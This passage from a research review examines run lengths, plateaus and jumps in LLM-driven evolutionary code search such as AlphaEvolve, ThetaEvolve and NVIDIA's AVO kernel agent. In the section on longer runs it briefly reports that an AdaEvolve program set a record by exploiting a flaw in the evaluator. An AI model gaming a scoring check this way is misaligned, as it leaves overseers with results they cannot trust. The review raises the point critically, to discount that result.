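The gains from longer runs are harder to interpret. AlphaEvolve's result of 0.8962 on the second autocorrelation inequality came from a quick experiment. After Boyer and Li reached 0.9016 with gradient-based methods, Georgiev and colleagues ran their own experiment for longer. AlphaEvolve also began using gradient-based methods within a few hours, and it reached 0.961 several hours later. The first experiment had stopped too early to show what the search could do. But the final function has 50,000 separate steps, so some of the improvement may come from its much finer detail rather than from the longer run.

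On several open conjectures, including Crouzeix's and Sidorenko's, the system found no counterexample. If these conjectures are true, no counterexample exists and a flat curve was the right outcome, but a stuck search would produce the same curve.

Georgiev and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve works best with smooth scores that it can improve gradually. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, they used a continuous score based on distances instead of counting the touching pairs, and this made the search faster and more successful. A count would not have changed until two cylinders touched, so the same progress would have looked like a plateau followed by a jump.

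People also improved the experiments between runs. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert on the problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts spending many months finding the constraints and scores that led it to valid solutions. The final run starts with what its users learned from the earlier ones, and its curve doesn't show how much the users contributed to the result.

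### How long the published runs were

Published run sizes differ by a factor of more than ten thousand. A ShinkaEvolve run used about 150 calls, while a ThetaEvolve run reportedly produced 204,800 candidates. Novikov and colleagues say that thousands of model samples are enough for AlphaEvolve, whereas FunSearch used millions. The table compares these runs with those studied by outside researchers.

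| System or study | Reported size of one run | Successive rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pelleriti and colleagues | 100 iterations | at most 100 |
| ShinkaEvolve | about 150 calls | at most about 150 |
| Oved and colleagues | 200 iterations | at most 200 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 1,600 calls | 100 |
| AlphaEvolve | thousands of samples | not reported |
| ThetaEvolve | 204,800 candidates | depends on the batch size |
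| FunSearch | about 2 million programs | not reported |

None of these is a record of thousands of successive rounds. The three outside studies clearly report their number of rounds, but none ran more than 200. The larger runs produced many candidates in parallel, so the number of rounds can't be worked out from the total number of candidates alone. For instance, 204,800 candidates produced in batches of 512 would take only 400 rounds.

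FunSearch's runs were probably long enough to include thousands of rounds. With 160 evaluators working for two days on two million programs, each program had about 14 seconds of evaluation time on average. At that pace, a chain in which every program waited for its parent's score could have been around 12,000 steps long. But if the system had picked parents at random from all earlier programs, the two-millionth program would have been only about 15 steps from the start. FunSearch's actual lineages could have been almost any length in between, and the supplement gives no figures for them.

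AlphaEvolve's mathematical runs seem to have involved far fewer successive steps. In the Thomson problem, which asks for the lowest-energy arrangement of electrons on a sphere, Georgiev and colleagues matched the best known results for fewer than 50 electrons within an hour. Larger cases took on the order of ten hours to level off. In search mode, ten hours allows at most 360 successive evaluations of 100 seconds each, or 36 of 1,000 seconds. On the Kakeya needle problem, AlphaEvolve improved on a known construction after 5 to 10 evolution steps, which took one to two hours. A thousand steps at that rate would take more than a week.

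Some tasks allow even fewer rounds. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing time to evaluate a single candidate. They warn that slow evaluations limit how many successive changes the system can make unless many machines share the work. One matrix multiplication program came from 15 successive changes, but even that is not especially many for a run of thousands of samples. If parents were chosen at random, the five-thousandth program would already be about nine changes from the start.

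### Whether full AlphaEvolve traces are public

To check any of this directly, researchers would need a full trace of a run, with every candidate in order and its score, parent and ideally prompt. Georgiev and colleagues promised an online repository with code for some of their experiments and further details of the problems. They also thank colleagues for an interface that lets them publish experiments for others to explore. Parts of some runs may well be open to inspection, but they did not promise a complete trace, and it is uncertain whether one is public. The results notebook that accompanies the white paper provides the finished algorithms and constructions, which are enough to verify the final scores but not to show how the search reached them.

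Outsiders can make only limited comparisons with AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* could run OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve with matched settings and budgets, but for AlphaEvolve it relied on reported scores. It matched or beat those scores on 5 of 9 problems, but final scores don't show which system needed fewer calls to reach them.

Outside users may be able to fill part of the gap. AlphaEvolve's commercial version became generally available in July 2026, according to an update to the announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*. Customers could presumably have their evaluator record every program it receives and the score it returns. Repeated runs on one problem would then give complete best-so-far curves, although the records wouldn't necessarily include each program's parent.

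## Diminishing returns and plateaus

A complete record of a run would still leave the question of what its flat stretches mean. Some are only luck, since independent draws have an even chance of producing no new record between draw *n* and draw 2*n*. But when many runs stop at the same score, or one run stays flat for hundreds of rounds while others climb, there is probably another reason. Four are worth telling apart, because they have different remedies:

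- The search has reached the best possible score, and no further effort will help.
- The population is stuck near one design. The model could write a better one, but the programs in its prompt keep it close to the old one, or selection throws out the better design while it is still rough. A fresh run or a more varied store of programs may help.
- The model rarely proposes the better design, whatever programs it sees. More calls, a hint or a stronger model may help.
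- The task is posed in a way that blocks better solutions, for example through the kind of program it asks for. Someone has to change the task.

All four produce the same flat curve, so telling them apart requires other evidence, such as the programs themselves, other runs on the same task, or a proof of the limit.

Proofs that a score is optimal are rare for the tasks in this field, and the best known score is a poor substitute. One task is to fit 11 unit hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. *ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) lists the records for the larger hexagon's side length: 3.9434 by hand, 3.9301 from AlphaEvolve, 3.9249 from general-purpose optimization software and 3.9245 from the paper's own system. A run that levelled off at 3.930 would have looked finished when AlphaEvolve held the record. The paper's system also improved 53 of 90 arrangements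 of points on spheres in a catalogue that experts had built up over decades.

### Inside the stalled runs

*Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of stalled runs. It covers five open models: Qwen3 with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Two of its three tasks are familiar: packing 26 circles and a Heilbronn problem with 11 points in a triangle. The third, min-max distance, is to place 16 points in the plane so that the closest pair is as far apart as possible relative to the farthest pair. A score of 1 matches the best published result. The experiments used greedy selection, budgets of 8 to 512 calls (up to 128 for the two smallest models) and ten runs per setting.

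For each task, Xing and colleagues then read the programs from ten runs of the 8-billion model, each with 512 rounds and one child per round. On circle packing, the model wrote two kinds of program. One lays out rows of equal circles and can't score much beyond 0.89. The other uses such rows as a first guess and passes the centres and radii to a numerical optimizer from SciPy, a standard Python library, which brings the score to about 1. In one run, the model first called the optimizer in round 13, and the score reached 0.998 by round 24. In another, it wrote only row layouts for 437 rounds. The best sum of radii at that point was 2.167, which matches to three decimals the sum for program A, the plain 6 × 6 grid in the invented example. The model first called the optimizer in round 438, and the score rose from 0.82 to 0.98.

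On min-max distance, six runs settled on programs that called an optimizer from a poor starting arrangement, and they ended between 0.58 and 0.95. One of these had reached 0.675 by round 8 and accepted no new programs in the remaining 504 rounds. The three best runs all used a simple construction instead, with five points on an inner circle and eleven on an outer one, which scores 0.9603 and needs about fifteen lines of code.

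A Heilbronn run stalled in a different way. Its best program searched the whole unit square, although the points must lie inside a triangle, and applied a fixed penalty for each point outside the triangle. The evaluator rejects any arrangement with such a point, and 465 of the next 466 children scored zero.

Other runs with the same model scored higher, so none of these runs had reached the best possible score. It is less clear whether the population was stuck or the better design was rare. Suppose the model had a constant chance of 1 in 100 per round of calling the optimizer on circle packing. About one run in 80 would then go 437 rounds without it, so one such delay among ten runs would be unusual but not astonishing. In the min-max runs, the population seems more likely to have been stuck. Greedy selection would have accepted the two-circle construction at any time, because its score of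 0.96 was higher than any in those runs. The model apparently didn't produce a working version of it with an optimizer program in the prompt, though it did in three other runs. A direct test would be to give the model the stuck program and the original starting program a few hundred times each, and count how often each leads to the better design.

Selection can also cause a plateau, because a good idea may score badly until every detail is right. Kravatskiy and colleagues needed about 20 exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro to reproduce a known arrangement of 592 spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions. The intermediate versions had fewer than 100 valid spheres. An evolutionary search would probably have dropped the idea long before it worked.

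*ThetaEvolve* tests the population's role more cleanly. It varied the size of the program store from 70 to 10,000, along with the archive and the number of islands, while keeping the model and task the same. The small store was ahead for roughly the first 20,000 programs because the search returned to high scorers more often. After that it gained very little, while the large store kept improving, so the small store's plateau can't have been the limit of the model or the task. However, the test used three runs per setting and a model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

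### What successive rounds add to best-of-N

Most of the stalls above happened with one child per round. Xing and colleagues also tried many other ways of splitting each budget between rounds and children, including a single round, which is equivalent to best-of-N. With the 8-billion model and 128 calls, the best split beat best-of-N by 0.119 on circle packing and 0.102 on min-max distance. With 512 calls, the advantages were only 0.009 on circle packing and 0.016 on min-max distance.

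The advantage at 512 calls is small for a different reason on each task. On circle packing, best-of-N had already reached 0.989, so there was hardly anything left to gain. On min-max distance, the best split stopped at 0.960, the score of the two-circle construction, and best-of-N came close to it. The table gives the results for 512 calls.

| Task | Model | Best-of-N | Best split | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
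| Circle packing | Qwen3 8B | 0.989 | 0.999 | 0.13 |
| Circle packing | Qwen3 14B | 0.926 | 0.980 | 0.07 |
| Circle packing | Llama 8B | 0.843 | 0.843 | 1.00 |
| Min-max distance | Qwen3 8B | 0.944 | 0.960 | 0.64 |
| Min-max distance | Qwen3 14B | 0.867 | 0.981 | < 0.001 |
| Min-max distance | Llama 8B | 0.673 | 0.843 | 0.23 |
| Heilbronn | Qwen3 8B | 0.339 | 0.672 | 0.002 |
| Heilbronn | Llama 8B | 0.047 | 0.253 | 0.013 |

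The *p* column corrects for a bias in the comparison. The best split is the highest of about ten averages, so it will usually beat best-of-N even if the split makes no difference. Xing and colleagues shuffled the scores among the splits 20,000 times and counted how often the shuffled data gave an equally large gain. By this test, successive rounds clearly helped in three of the eight rows. Llama's gain of 0.170 on min-max distance looks large but could well be noise. On circle packing, Llama scored 0.843 with or without feedback, which is consistent with the model rarely proposing anything better.

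The level that best-of-N reaches also depends on the prompt. A score of 0.989 corresponds to a sum of radii of about 2.61. In the token comparison by Oved and colleagues, independent sampling with gpt-5-mini leveled off near 2.53 after many more draws. Their prompt contained only the task description, while each call here also included a starting program, which may explain part of the difference.

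How a budget is split can matter more than whether there is any feedback at all. These are the average scores of the 8-billion model with 512 calls, written as rounds × children per round:

| Task | 512 × 1 | 256 × 2 | 128 × 4 | 64 × 8 | 1 × 512 (best-of-N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.988 | 0.991 | 0.989 |
| Min-max distance | 0.820 | 0.905 | 0.941 | 0.948 | 0.944 |
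| Heilbronn | 0.644 | 0.678 | 0.550 | 0.549 | 0.339 |

On min-max distance, the deepest search did much worse than no evolution. With one child per round, a run stays with the first design that scores reasonably well, whereas 512 independent draws are likely to include the two-circle construction.

### A formula for the score gap

Xing and colleagues summarize such results with one formula. Let *V* be the average best score over the ten runs of a setting, so that 1 − *V* is the score gap. For *T* rounds of *N* children each,

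log(1 − *V*) = β₀ + *a* log *T* + *b* log *N* + *c* log *T* log *N*,

with natural logarithms. They fitted the four coefficients separately for each model and task, using only settings that scored below 0.97.

When *N* = 1, log *N* is zero and the formula reduces to

1 − *V* = e^β₀ *T*^*a*.

Doubling the number of rounds then multiplies the gap by 2^*a*. For the 8-billion-parameter model, *a* is −0.602 on circle packing and −0.208 on min-max distance, so doubling the rounds leaves 66 per cent of the gap on the first task and 87 per cent on the second. Halving the gap takes about 3 times as many rounds on circle packing and about 28 times as many on min-max distance.

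A power law in the gap does not prove accumulation, since independent draws can also produce one. The formula gives the baseline for independent draws when there is only a single round. Log *T* is then zero, and each doubling of the number of draws multiplies the gap by 2^*b*.

| Task (Qwen3 8B) | Gap left after doubling the rounds, one child each | Gap left after doubling the draws, one round |
|---|---|---|
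| Circle packing | 66% | 71% |
| Min-max distance | 87% | 82% |
| Heilbronn | 78% | 89% |

Rounds are worth only slightly more than independent draws on circle packing, less on min-max distance, and clearly more on the Heilbronn problem.

The coefficient *c* describes how the effect of depth depends on breadth. With *N* children per round, doubling the number of rounds multiplies the gap by 2^(*a* + *c* log *N*). On min-max distance, *c* is −0.106, so extra rounds reduce the gap more when each round has more children. Doubling the rounds leaves 87 per cent of the gap with one child per round and 71 per cent with 16. On circle packing, *c* can't be distinguished from zero.

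For a fixed budget *C* = *T* × *N*, substituting log *N* = log *C* − log *T* makes the right-hand side a quadratic in log *T*. When *c* is negative, its lowest point is at

log *T* = (*a* − *b* + *c* log *C*) / (2*c*).

On min-max distance, splitting 512 calls into about 15 rounds of 33 children gives a score of 0.959. The best split in the experiment scored 0.960.

The formula can be accurate near the middle of the tested range but is unreliable at the edges. For circle packing with 512 rounds of one child, it gives a gap of 0.023, about seven times the measured gap of 0.003. The fit had excluded this setting because it scored above 0.97. For a single Heilbronn call, the formula gives a gap of 1.8, which would require an impossible negative score. Extrapolating beyond the tested range is even riskier. Taken literally, the min-max formula implies that narrowing the gap to 0.01 with one child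 per round would take about 240 million rounds. But the average it describes mixes runs that found the two-circle construction with runs that were stuck far below it, and its slope would change completely if the model found a third design or a user mentioned one in the prompt.

Xing and colleagues call the fit "a descriptive summary, not a predictive law". It explains only a third of the variation for Llama on circle packing. It also measures the gap to the best published score, which is not a true limit. One of their own search methods reached 1.0003 on circle packing, which makes the gap negative and its logarithm undefined.

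### Longer runs or more runs

If single runs often get stuck early, it may be better to keep several going. Xing and colleagues tried this with three *bandit* rules, which divide 512 calls among ten parallel runs, favouring those that seem promising while still testing the others. On min-max distance with the 8-billion-parameter model, the average score rose from 0.820 for one run with 512 rounds to about 0.960 with each bandit rule.

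That is again the score of the two-circle construction. Parallel runs kept the search from getting stuck on a worse design, but it then plateaued at the best design this model usually finds. The 14-billion-parameter model reached 0.991 to 0.997 under the same rules, so the second plateau seems to come from the smaller model's proposals. The bandit's benefits were less consistent on the Heilbronn problem. One rule raised the score from 0.68 to 0.87 with two children per round (standard error 0.17), but lowered it from 0.55 to 0.33 with four.

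Oved and colleagues examined the same trade-off with OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve. They used their logs to calculate the expected best score for every combination of run count and run length, up to forty runs of 200 iterations. AdaEvolve stopped improving at iteration 40 on transaction scheduling, and EvoX at iteration 60 on PRISM. The other seven pairings of strategy and task, across the three systems tasks, stopped between iterations 83 and 171. They conclude that longer runs stop helping early and that the remaining calls would be better used for more runs.

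These stopping points are weaker evidence than they seem. Because nearly all forty runs are included, the stopping point is essentially the iteration at which the best program in the whole set appeared. If every candidate were an independent draw, that program would be equally likely to appear at any iteration from 1 to 200. One pairing in five would then stop by iteration 40, and the average stopping point would be about 100. The nine reported stopping points average 122. The scheduling case is weaker still because the AdaEvolve program that set the record at iteration 40 exploited a flaw in the evaluator.

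The scores on PRISM are better evidence of a plateau. EvoX runs averaged 26.254 and the best of the forty scored 26.256, so nearly all of them must have stopped at about the same level. The best OpenEvolve run also scored 26.256. But AdaEvolve reached 26.788 with the same model and evaluator, so neither of these limited scores to 26.256. AdaEvolve's runs averaged 26.285, as expected if about two of its forty runs got past the common level and the rest stopped there.

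Cloudcast was not the only task on which the order of the strategies depended on the number of runs:

| Task | Order with one run | Order with the best of forty |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | AdaEvolve, EvoX, OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve, then EvoX and OpenEvolve tied |
| Cloudcast | AdaEvolve, OpenEvolve, EvoX | EvoX, AdaEvolve, OpenEvolve |
| Transaction scheduling | AdaEvolve, EvoX, OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve, OpenEvolve, EvoX |
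| Heilbronn | AdaEvolve, EvoX, OpenEvolve | EvoX, AdaEvolve, OpenEvolve |
| Circle packing | EvoX, AdaEvolve, OpenEvolve | EvoX, AdaEvolve, OpenEvolve |

Flawed scoring affects the reversals on scheduling and Cloudcast, which leaves Heilbronn as the cleanest case. There, AdaEvolve led by about 3 per cent with one run, and EvoX led by 0.7 per cent with forty. EvoX's lead is small and compares only the best run of each strategy, so another forty runs could easily reverse it.

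Oved and colleagues also resampled their runs 2,000 times to see how often a smaller budget would give a different order from the full one. The order steadily became more stable as the number of runs grew, but as the runs got longer, it stabilized only late. They acknowledge that how long a run should be on a new task is still an open question.

### Changing the task

More runs can't remove a plateau that comes from the way the task is posed. In the usual set-up, the model has to write a whole optimization program, including how it starts, improves a solution, escapes dead ends and determines when to stop. Kravatskiy and colleagues suspected that this is too much to get right at once. Their system, ImprovEvolve, has the model write three smaller functions: one to generate a starting solution, one to improve a given solution, and one to disturb a solution by an adjustable amount.

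Fixed code then combines the functions in a method called *basin-hopping*. It generates several starting solutions, improves each one and keeps the best. It then repeatedly disturbs this solution, improves the result and accepts it if it is at least as good as the current one. Within each cycle, the disturbances start very large and shrink, so the search first tries to leave the current region and then refines the current solution.

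Kravatskiy and colleagues compared this version with the ordinary one using the same evolutionary framework, settings and time limits, with three runs each. On the hexagon problem, the average side length fell from 3.9309 to 3.9261 (*p* = 0.009). On the second autocorrelation inequality, where higher is better, the average rose from 0.9430 to 0.9494 (*p* = 0.049), though with so few runs this difference is fairly uncertain. The best unedited program for this problem reached 0.9512, well short of AlphaEvolve's 0.96102.

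The final step past AlphaEvolve needed human help. The evolved program worked at resolutions of up to 32,768 steps, too few to represent AlphaEvolve's 50,000-step function, and it overwrote very small values. An expert removed both limits, let the number of steps grow to 1.6 million and allowed the optimizer more iterations. The edited program then started from AlphaEvolve's own solution and reached 0.96258 after fifteen rounds of perturbing and improving it.

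This is a good example of a plateau that more calls might never have ended, because the obstacle was a handful of constants in the code. It is weaker evidence for the new way of posing the task, because the record combines AlphaEvolve's solution, a much finer resolution and a person who knew what to change. Splitting the program into parts still made the edit possible, since the improving function can start from any solution, including someone else's.

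Gemini 3 Pro did not match the expert when Kravatskiy and colleagues asked it to adjust the constants in both versions of the hexagon program. Its edits caused the ordinary program to produce overlapping hexagons and worsened the ImprovEvolve program's result from 3.9245 to 3.9270.

Smaller changes to a task can also end a plateau or prevent one. ShinkaEvolve's prompt for circle packing includes a hint to use SciPy's optimizer, and the system scored 0.9986 with the 8-billion-parameter model in tests by Xing and colleagues. OpenEvolve, whose prompt lacks the hint, scored 0.828. But greedy search with OpenEvolve's prompt reached 0.9985 because the model eventually found the optimizer by itself, so the hint mainly saved time on this task.

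### Slow gains over thousands of samples

Xing and colleagues and Oved and colleagues studied only fairly short runs, which can't show whether small gains continue for thousands of calls. In *Algorithm Discovery with LLMs*, Surina, Mansouri and colleagues (2025) ran a version of FunSearch ten times for each combination of model and task, with 22,400 samples per run. They used models of 1 to 3.8 billion parameters on three tasks: bin packing, the travelling salesman problem (finding a short route through a set of cities) and flatpack (covering a grid with small blocks). Each prompt produced eight programs, so a run contained 2,800 prompts. Split among six separate islands, this allows about 470 successive rounds on each.

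The table gives the average distance of the best program from the optimum, so lower is better. The last column is for EvoTune, a version that also trains the model during the run.

| Task | Model | 9,600 samples | 16,000 | 22,400 | 22,400 with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin packing | Llama | 4.44 | 3.99 | 3.61 | 3.23 |
| Bin packing | Phi | 3.69 | 3.27 | 3.03 | 2.80 |
| Bin packing | Granite | 3.15 | 3.07 | 2.96 | 2.85 |
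| Travelling salesman | Llama | 2.545 | 2.533 | 2.525 | 2.504 |
| Travelling salesman | Phi | 2.556 | 2.543 | 2.535 | 2.509 |
| Travelling salesman | Granite | 2.515 | 2.497 | 2.488 | 2.476 |
| Flatpack | Llama | 0.144 | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.112 |
| Flatpack | Phi | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.109 | 0.103 |

Without training, the average score in every row was still improving when sampling ended. In all rows but one, however, the second block of 6,400 samples brought a smaller improvement than the first. With Llama on bin packing, each doubling of samples closed about 16 per cent of the remaining gap.

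Chance alone could produce a curve like this. With independent draws, a run would set an average of 0.85 new records between samples 9,600 and 22,400, and 43 per cent of runs would set none. Averaging ten such runs would give a smooth, slow improvement. Surina and colleagues compare their two versions of the search with each other but not with a best-of-N control, so the slow gains don't show how much building on earlier samples improved the later ones.

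The task itself may limit the travelling salesman results. All three models, with and without training, ended between 2.47 and 2.54. The evolved program only supplies penalties to a fixed route-improving procedure, which runs for a set number of rounds. This procedure may well account for most of the remaining gap, in which case no evolved program could close it.

### Training the model during the run

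If a plateau comes from what the model tends to propose, one remedy is to change the model. EvoTune pauses the search after every 3,200 samples and trains the model on pairs of its own outputs, making it more likely to write something like the better one in each pair. Each training phase starts from the original model but uses good programs from the whole run so far. The method also penalizes the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, to keep its proposals varied.

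Training improved the final average in every row of the table. On bin packing, the trained models did at least as well as the untrained ones with about 29% fewer samples (16,000 instead of 22,400). But these counts exclude the computation used for training and for tuning, in which Surina and colleagues tested several learning rates for each model on bin packing.

It isn't clear that training raised the plateau, because neither version had reached one. Surina and colleagues report that the advantage of training usually grew as the search went on, and they suggest that larger budgets could increase it further. Their main measure is the average of the best 50 programs. Between 16,000 and 22,400 samples, the advantage for the single best program shrank on bin packing with all three models and grew only slightly on the other tasks in the table.

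*ThetaEvolve* is a better test because its untrained searches ran longer than its trained ones. In the trained searches, it trains the model after every step of 512 programs, using the evaluator's score as the reward. The table gives averages over three runs, with the number of steps in brackets. The autocorrelation task is a third inequality from the same family, where lower is better. The Hadamard task is to find the 29×29 matrix with the largest possible determinant.

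| Task | Model | Search alone | Longer search alone | Search with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | 1.5B | 2.027 (200) | 2.099 (600) | 2.350 (200) |
| Circle packing | 8B | 2.63542 (65) | 2.63595 (100) | 2.63598 (65) |
| Autocorrelation | 1.5B | 1.683 (200) | 1.677 (600) | 1.641 (200) |
| Autocorrelation | 8B | 1.550 (65) | 1.549 (100) | 1.521 (65) |
| Hadamard matrix | 1.5B | 0.326 (100) | 0.492 (300) | 0.481 (100) |
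| Hadamard matrix | 8B | 0.550 (65) | 0.552 (100) | 0.570 (65) |

The autocorrelation result for the 8-billion model is the most convincing case of a raised plateau. Without training, the best of the three runs was 1.5084 after 65 steps and still 1.5084 after 100, in spite of nearly 18,000 additional programs. With training, the best run reached 1.4930 in 65 steps. The small model also improved much more on circle packing with training than with three times as many steps of search alone. (Another table in *ThetaEvolve* lists these trained runs at 307,200 programs, which would be 600 steps. In that case the comparison is at equal length and the difference is still large.)

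On other tasks, training made little difference to the final score. The 8-billion-parameter model reached almost the same circle packing score with or without it, because both versions were close to the best known result. On the Hadamard task, the small model without the training caught up with the trained one on average when it had three times as many steps, so training mostly saved time. With only three runs per version, the smaller differences could be luck.

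*ThetaEvolve* also tests where the improvement comes from. It stops training the small model after 150 steps on circle packing and starts a new search with it. This search improved faster than one with the original model and reached a higher score. The trained model also did better on average on tasks it had not trained on. So the training had changed what the model tends to write, and the final program of such a run can't show how far selection alone would have taken the original model. Kravatskiy and colleagues mention another system that uses reinforcement learning this way, TTT-Discover, from *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2026).

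Training the model did not remove the need for a store of earlier programs. When *ThetaEvolve* trained the model but always gave it the initial program to improve, the results were worse than with search and no training. The paper explains that the model is extremely unlikely to write an advanced program in one step, so it hardly ever receives a reward for one. With the store, it only has to improve slightly on a program that is already good.

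## Sudden jumps and steady small gains

Some runs improve through many small steps, while others seem to get most of their score from a few large ones. The pattern a curve shows depends partly on how its author measures a step.

### What counts as a jump

One way to measure a rise is by its share of the run's total gain. If the best-so-far score goes from *M*(0) to *M*(*T*), a rise at candidate *t* has the share

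(*M*(*t*) − *M*(*t* − 1)) / (*M*(*T*) − *M*(0)).

A rise counts as a jump here if its share of the total gain is at least one third. This threshold is arbitrary, but any other would have the same difficulty, which an invented run illustrates. A search for a faster program tries ten candidates and cuts the best running time from 100 milliseconds to 20. Six of the candidates set a new best time, and the other four leave it unchanged.

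| Candidate | Best time (ms) | Share of gain in milliseconds | Share in runs per second | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50% | 17% | 32% |
| 3 | 50 | 13% | 8% | 11% |
| 5 | 45 | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| 6 | 40 | 6% | 7% | 7% |
| 8 | 25 | 19% | 38% | 29% |
| 10 | 20 | 6% | 25% | 14% |

The run has one jump, at candidate 1, when progress is measured in milliseconds, and one jump, at candidate 8, when it is measured in runs per second. It has no jump on a log scale, where halving the time always counts the same.

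Grouping the candidates into generations again changes whether the run appears to have jumps. If the system works in two generations of five candidates each, the best time falls from 100 to 45 and then from 45 to 20. Each generation brings about half of the total gain on the log scale, so a run that had no jumps before grouping now has two. A crude starting program can also hide later jumps, because the first sensible candidate accounts for most of the total gain.

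Jumps of this size are ordinary even in a search that learns nothing. If the six rises were records among independent draws with an exponential tail, they would all have the same expected size, but the largest would still account for 41 per cent of the gain on average ((1 + 1/2 + … + 1/6)/6).

Whether a stretch counts as a plateau also depends on the tolerance. *ExpEvolve* (2026), a search system that changes its strategy when progress stalls, detects a plateau when the best scores of the last few generations agree to within one part in 10,000. On the 26-circle problem, that is about 0.00026. AlphaEvolve's and ShinkaEvolve's results differ by 0.00012, so a rise from one to the other would still count as part of a plateau.

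### Forty kernel versions in seven days

The most detailed report of jumps is NVIDIA's *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026), in which a coding agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 worked for seven days on an attention kernel, the low-level program that computes a Transformer's central operation on a graphics processor. The agent consults earlier versions and hardware manuals, edits the code and tests it, repeating this until it has a version worth committing, rather than writing one new version per request.

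The agent explored more than 500 directions and committed 40 versions. The final kernel was up to 3.5 per cent faster than NVIDIA's cuDNN library and up to 10.5 per cent faster than FlashAttention-4, both of which had taken experts months to tune.

Chen and colleagues write that the kernel's speed rose in steps separated by plateaus, and they attribute the five largest gains to versions 8, 13, 20, 30 and 33. For three of these, they give the gain over the previous version. They report results separately for non-causal attention and for causal attention, in which each token can use information only from itself and earlier tokens.

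| Version | Main change | Non-causal gain | Causal gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | interleaves the two main matrix multiplications and uses a bitmask for causal attention | not given | not given |
| 13 | computes the softmax in a single pass | not given | not given |
| 20 | removes a branch from the rescaling step | 8.1% | 1.6% |
| 30 | starts correcting the first output while the second is still in progress | 1.1% | 0.4% |
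| 33 | moves registers to the threads that run short of them | 2.1% | about 0 |

Version 20 changes only a small amount of code. The kernel works through its input in blocks, keeps a running maximum, and rescales its partial result whenever the maximum changes. Version 19 checked each time whether rescaling was necessary. Version 20 always computes the scaling factor and substitutes 1 when the maximum has stayed the same. The extra arithmetic takes less time than the check, which forced threads to wait for one another. Without the branch, the kernel could also use a faster instruction for keeping memory accesses in order.

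This is the largest of the three measured steps on non-causal attention, with a gain about four times that of version 33 and seven times that of version 30. One of the five largest gains in the whole run was only about 1 per cent, which would be considered a small refinement in many other settings. On causal attention, the gain from version 33 is within the measurement noise.

The last two changes are better evidence that improvements build on each other than the shape of the curve is, because chance could produce the same shape. After version 30, the threads that correct the output ran at the same time as a matrix multiplication and could delay the whole kernel. They also had too few registers, the processor's fastest storage. Chen and colleagues attribute the gain from version 33's register change to this bottleneck, so the second change seems to have helped because of the first. Applying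 the register change directly to version 29 would test that explanation.

A flaw in the evaluator can also produce a jump, but that is unlikely to explain the overall result here. The final kernel was faster on average than both rivals across 80 combinations of input size and masking, and the scoring had used only eight of them.

### The trials between commits

The curve for this run has one point per committed version. The agent commits a version only if it gives correct results and at least matches the best earlier score, so failed attempts don't appear. Over seven days, the agent explored 500 directions, about one every 20 minutes, and committed 40 versions, about one every four hours. That averages more than 12 directions per commit, but the number could vary widely. The ten commits from version 20 to version 30 might have taken a dozen attempts or 200. A plot of every attempt would have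 steps of the same height, but the plateaus between them would be longer, and their relative lengths might be quite different.

The plateaus may also contain real progress. Chen and colleagues report that successive versions on a plateau made no measurable difference, but that the smaller refinements were substantial when taken together. Both can be true if most of the individual gains were too small to distinguish from noise. For example, ten gains of 0.3 per cent would add up to about 3 per cent, roughly as much as versions 30 and 33 contributed together on non-causal attention.

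The agent also had a supervising mechanism to help it leave plateaus, which detected when the search had stalled, reviewed its history and suggested new directions. Chen and colleagues tested its effect in 24-hour runs on two other kernels. Without the supervisor, the final kernels took 88 per cent longer to run on one task and 48 per cent longer on the other. The stalls followed recurring patterns, such as alternating between fast but incorrect versions and correct but slower ones. Some of the jumps in the seven-day run may therefore have followed a change of direction that selection by score alone would not have produced. Comparing a log of the supervisor's interventions with the commits would help to settle this.

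### Fifteen models over thirty generations

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*. They ran 15 models on eight tasks, with two 30-generation runs for each pairing of model and task. Most tasks had ten new candidates per generation. They call any improvement in the best-so-far score, however small, a *breakthrough*, and define the breakthrough rate as the fraction of generations that contain one.

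The main regression predicts the best final score and uses 119 data points, each for one model on one task. All variables are in standard deviations. Each task has its own intercept, which removes differences in difficulty, and the standard errors allow for correlation between results from the same model.

| Predictors in the regression | Coefficient | *p* | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
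| Average novelty | −0.027 | 0.71 | 0.1% |
| One-shot ability | 0.322 | 0.016 | 10.3% |
| Breakthrough rate | 0.445 | < 0.001 | 19.8% |
| One-shot ability and breakthrough rate | 0.226 and 0.389 | 0.076 and < 0.001 | 24.6% |

Novelty is a candidate's distance from the most similar earlier one. One-shot ability is measured from 12 answers that the model wrote without feedback, at six levels of randomness. A breakthrough rate one standard deviation above average went with a final score 0.445 standard deviations higher, while novelty had almost no relationship with it. The models' ranking could change considerably during the search. On a common scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4o went from a one-shot score of 53.3 to a final score of 77.4, while Mistral-24B went from 42.8 to 81.6, the highest final average of any model.

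Part of the link between breakthroughs and final scores is arithmetic, because the final score equals the starting score plus the sum of all the rises. All models began from the same initial population on each task, so a run with more rises will tend to finish higher. The regression also ignores the size of the rises. Nine tiny improvements and one enormous one give the same breakthrough rate as ten equal improvements. The regression therefore can't support the claim by Zhang and colleagues that good runs make frequent small gains instead of rare large ones. They have published their trajectories, so other researchers could test the claim by calculating how much of each run's total gain came from its largest rise.

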